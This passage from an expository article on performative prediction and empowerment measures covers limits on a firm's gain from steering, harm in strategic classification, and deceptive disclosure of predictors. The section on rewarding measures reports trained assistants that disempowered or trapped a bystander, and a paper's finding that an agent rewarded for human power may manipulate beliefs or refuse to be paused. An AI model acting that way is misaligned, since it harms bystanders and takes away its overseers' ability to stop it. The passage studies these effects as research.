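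Suppose the search engine forecasts clicks on result A so as to minimize squared error. With A on top, its best forecast is 43%, and the average squared error is 0.245. With B on top, its best forecast is 24%, and the error drops to 0.182 because rarer clicks are easier to predict. Steering therefore reduces the error by 0.063. Since L is 1 and P is 0.19, the limit on this reduction is 0.38, about six times the actual value.

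Suppose the engine already has B on top. Its performative power is still 0.19, but the only available change would make clicks harder to predict, so it can gain nothing by steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm with no performative power to a price taker in economics, which has to accept conditions as they are. A firm with a lot of power can change conditions, but it may not want any of the changes available to it.

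Low values for individual firms also don't rule out steering by the firms together. Hardt and colleagues show that in a Nash equilibrium, the error of each firm's predictor on the existing data exceeds the lowest possible error by at most L times that firm's performative power. If every firm has little power, they therefore all appear to be only learning from the data. But the same firms could profit from steering if they combined their power by colluding.

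### The same limit from capacity

If the loss is always between 0 and 1, a fixed predictor's average error can differ between two populations by no more than their total variation. The limit from Pinsker's inequality puts any two distributions the firm can produce within √(2C) of each other, with C in nats. Using this in the first and third parts of the proof gives

PR(θ_SL) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ 2√(2C).

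The action set must include φ, and C must be the capacity for one randomly chosen person's complete data point.

This limit relies on the theorem that capacity is the radius of the set of distributions. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives a short proof. A clerk chooses a code without knowing which predictor is in use, and an opponent chooses how often to use each predictor to waste as many bits as possible. By a minimax theorem, the waste is the same if the opponent chooses first. The clerk's best code is then the one designed for the resulting mix of distributions, and its average waste equals the mutual information. The opponent maximizes this, and the maximum is the capacity.

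Here are both limits for three cases from the previous section, with losses between 0 and 1 and data from the predictor now in place:

| Case | Limit from performative power (2LP) | Limit from capacity (2√(2C)) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with two orders | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Shop with 2²⁰ possible recommendations | 0.20 | 3.33 |
| Two groups of viewers trade places | 2 | 0 |

No gain can exceed 1, so a limit of 1 or more doesn't rule anything out. For the shop, only performative power gives a useful limit. For the two groups, capacity correctly shows that a platform recording only what people watch can't gain anything, because its data look the same before and after the exchange. If a firm meets the conditions for both limits, its gain can't exceed the smaller one.

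### Power and harm

Hardt and colleagues illustrate the effect of steering on people with strategic classification, in which people change their features to get accepted. They assume that each person has one feature, that the chance of a positive label rises with it, and that the distance between two values is the effort of changing from one to the other. A firm that only learns sets its threshold where a positive label becomes more likely than not. A firm that steers raises that threshold by Δγ, which is how much more acceptance is worth to people than rejection. Anyone up to Δγ below a threshold will change their feature to reach it, so the only people who reach the raised threshold are those who were above the old one before changing anything.

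In the earlier video example, natural lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes, promotion is worth 3 and each minute of change costs 1. Suppose the chance of viewers liking a channel rises evenly from 0 for the shortest videos to 1 for the longest. The learned minimum is then 10 minutes. But creators with natural lengths from 7 to 10 minutes lengthen their videos to reach it, and the platform misjudges 27.25% of channels. With a minimum of 13, it promotes exactly the creators whose natural lengths are above 10 and misjudges 25%.

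The platform gains 2.25 percentage points of accuracy. Creators between 10 and 13 minutes now have to stretch their videos for a promotion they used to get for nothing, and those between 7 and 10 lose theirs. The average creator is worse off by 0.45, and a creator at exactly 10 minutes spends the promotion's whole value on getting it. (Neither limit on the platform's gain is any use here. An error count jumps at the threshold, so L is infinite, and the capacity for these two minimums is 0.3 bits, which gives a limit of 1.29.)

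If the platform instead lowered the minimum from 10 minutes to 7, creators would move by 0.45 minutes on average, as far as when it raises the minimum to 13. But this time the average creator would be better off by 0.45. Displacement has no sign, so it is the same for both changes.

Hardt and colleagues warn that "harm and power are two distinct normative concepts" and that inferring one from the other takes further argument. They suggest recording features that matter to people, choosing a distance that reflects people's own costs and benefits, and including only actions the firm takes. Both changes in the video example meet the first two conditions. An investigator can tell them apart only by knowing that a platform seeking accuracy would raise the minimum.

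The size of the increase also depends on people being perfectly rational. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, assuming perfect rationality leads to the optimal rule that burdens people more than the optimal rule under any other assumption. Allowing for noisy responses leads to less demanding rules.

### Having influence and getting what one wants

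High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out how the two are connected. They start from a measure proposed by Heitzig and Potham (2026) in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which takes a list of goals and estimates the chance that the person would reach each one if they tried. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then define goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens. It measures how much an observer of events could learn about the goal. Their main theorem is a chain:

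floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from the person's actions ≤ empowerment.

The first step holds because an observer can guess that the person wanted whichever goal they reached. If people usually reach their goals, the guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality turns that accuracy into a minimum number of bits. This step assumes that the goals are equally likely and that no single course of events could satisfy two of them. The second step holds because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. The third holds for the same reason that effective empowerment can't exceed empowerment.

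Consider a machine with two buttons, one for each of two equally likely goals. The correct button works 90% of the time, and otherwise the machine displays an error. Someone who presses the button they want has 0.9 bits of goal revelation, directed information and empowerment, and the floor is 0.53 bits. Each of the following changes breaks one link:

| Change | Empowerment | Directed information | Goal revelation | Goals reached |
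|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| The person always presses the same button | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| The person presses at random | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 45% |
| Someone swaps the wires | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |

In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' own counterexample of the swapped wires, outcomes still identify the person's goal perfectly whenever the machine works, but the person always gets the outcome they didn't want. In their earlier example of the irrelevant switches, the option with more empowerment has a goal revelation of zero, while the useful option has the full 2 bits needed to identify which of four goals the person has. With more switches or more time, the useless option's empowerment can exceed the useful one's by any margin.

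These cases were chosen to be awkward, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states and, in every state, eight actions and five possible outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this agreement to a coin flip, which understates it, because two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. However, every outcome in these environments was a possible goal for somebody and nobody had swapped any wires, so agreement should be lower in practice.

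Performative power has versions of both problems. If the distance counts changes that nobody cares about, such as new video titles, a platform can score highly for trivial influence, as with the switches. An investigator can reduce this problem by choosing a better distance. The swapped-wires problem arises when people move a long way in a direction that neither they nor the firm wanted. No choice of distance can fix this, because a distance is the same in both directions.

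### Rewarding a measure and auditing with it

These gaps matter more when a designer trains an agent to increase a measure, because the agent may raise the number without providing what the designer wanted. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise the effective empowerment of a simulated user on a five-by-five grid. A bystander shared the grid but was not part of the reward. Compared with an assistant acting at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's effective empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistants could do.

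One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

Assistants trained to infer the user's goal and help with it did no better, reducing the bystander's effective empowerment in 49% to 96% of layouts. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Among assistants with this ability, those maximising the user's empowerment had the lowest rate, 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because their calculation already assumed a bystander who moves at random, so they had less reason to stop the movement. The definition counts any reduction, however small, so these rates don't measure how much empowerment the bystander lost.

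When the assistant was also rewarded for the bystander's empowerment, it raised that empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user then reached fewer goals.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) analyses the incentives of an agent rewarded for humanity's total power to reach goals. Such an agent may manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to let anyone pause it, or shift power from some people to others. The paper leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. An increase in that total can justify them only if the total measures what matters.

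Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of their measures is a safe objective, and they propose a way to monitor a deployed system instead. Let p be the share of interactions in which users reach the goal they were pursuing, and q the share expected by chance. If all goals are equally likely, then goal revelation is at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With ten possible goals, a user success rate p of 60% and a chance rate q of 10%, the formula gives 1.08 bits. An auditor can calculate this from logs if they record which goal each user was pursuing. The formula would still give 0.15 bits if users never succeeded, because consistent failure also provides some information about the goal, so the auditor needs to check that p is greater than q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this number because that would corrupt the measurement.

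The limit of 4LP reassures an auditor of performative power only if P is small, but trials give only lower bounds on P. Upper bounds have to come from assumptions about how people behave, such as those made in strategic classification.

A lower bound is enough when the complaint is about a specific action. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, alleges that Amazon steers shoppers away from offers outside its "Buy Box". A trial of that placement could estimate how many shoppers it steers. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues offer their search experiment as a blueprint for such investigations, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the same approach could compare search engines or assess whether a remedy has worked. Finding out whether shoppers ended up with worse products would require separate evidence.

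### Disclosing one predictor and using another

In the setting described so far, people respond to the predictor that the firm uses to make decisions. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that disclose one predictor, θ_D, and make decisions with another, θ_M. For example, an airline might advertise one fare on a comparison site and charge another on its own site. People respond to θ_D, the predictor they see, so the firm's risk is Risk(θ_M, D(θ_D)).

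In the loan example, a bank publishes repayment forecasts for two groups of applicants, and the forecasts influence who repays. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of the other would repay if the bank published 50% for both. For every 10 points the bank moves a group's forecast away from 50%, that group's repayment rate moves 1 point in the same direction.

| Bank | Published forecasts | Actual repayment | Forecasts used | Average squared error |
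|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% and 25% | 72.5% and 27.5% | 75% and 25% | 0.200 |
| Deceptive | 100% and 0% | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |

The honest bank does best by exaggerating slightly, because this makes applicants more predictable, but it pays for the exaggeration with less accurate forecasts. The deceptive bank can exaggerate much more in public and still be accurate in private. (The paper's own solution goes even further, with published forecasts of 150% and −50%.)

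Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that the best deceptive strategy is never worse for the firm than the best honest one, because the firm can still disclose its true predictor. Under standard conditions on the loss, the deceptive strategy is strictly better whenever the best honest predictor is not also the most accurate one for the data it produces, as in the loan example.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also consider firms that limit their own deception for fear of losing customers. In simulations of airline pricing and credit scoring, penalties strong enough to bring the published predictor close to the one in use also removed much of the firm's advantage. A firm choosing its own penalty would therefore probably choose a weak one, and the researchers conclude that users need protection from regulators. However, their simulated users never discover the deception, while real applicants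 may learn from repeated rejections that the bank doesn't use the rule it published.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues don't use performative power in their calculations, but the limit of 4LP applies to deceptive firms too. The third part of the proof compares one predictor's error on two populations, and the comparison holds whether that predictor or a disclosed one produced them. A deceptive firm therefore can't beat honest learning by more than 4LP, as long as the action set includes everything the firm could disclose.

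An auditor could easily leave those disclosures out. If the auditor had the bank replace its internal model but keep the published one, applicants would behave as before and the measured displacement would be zero, even though the bank could still change their behaviour by editing its website.
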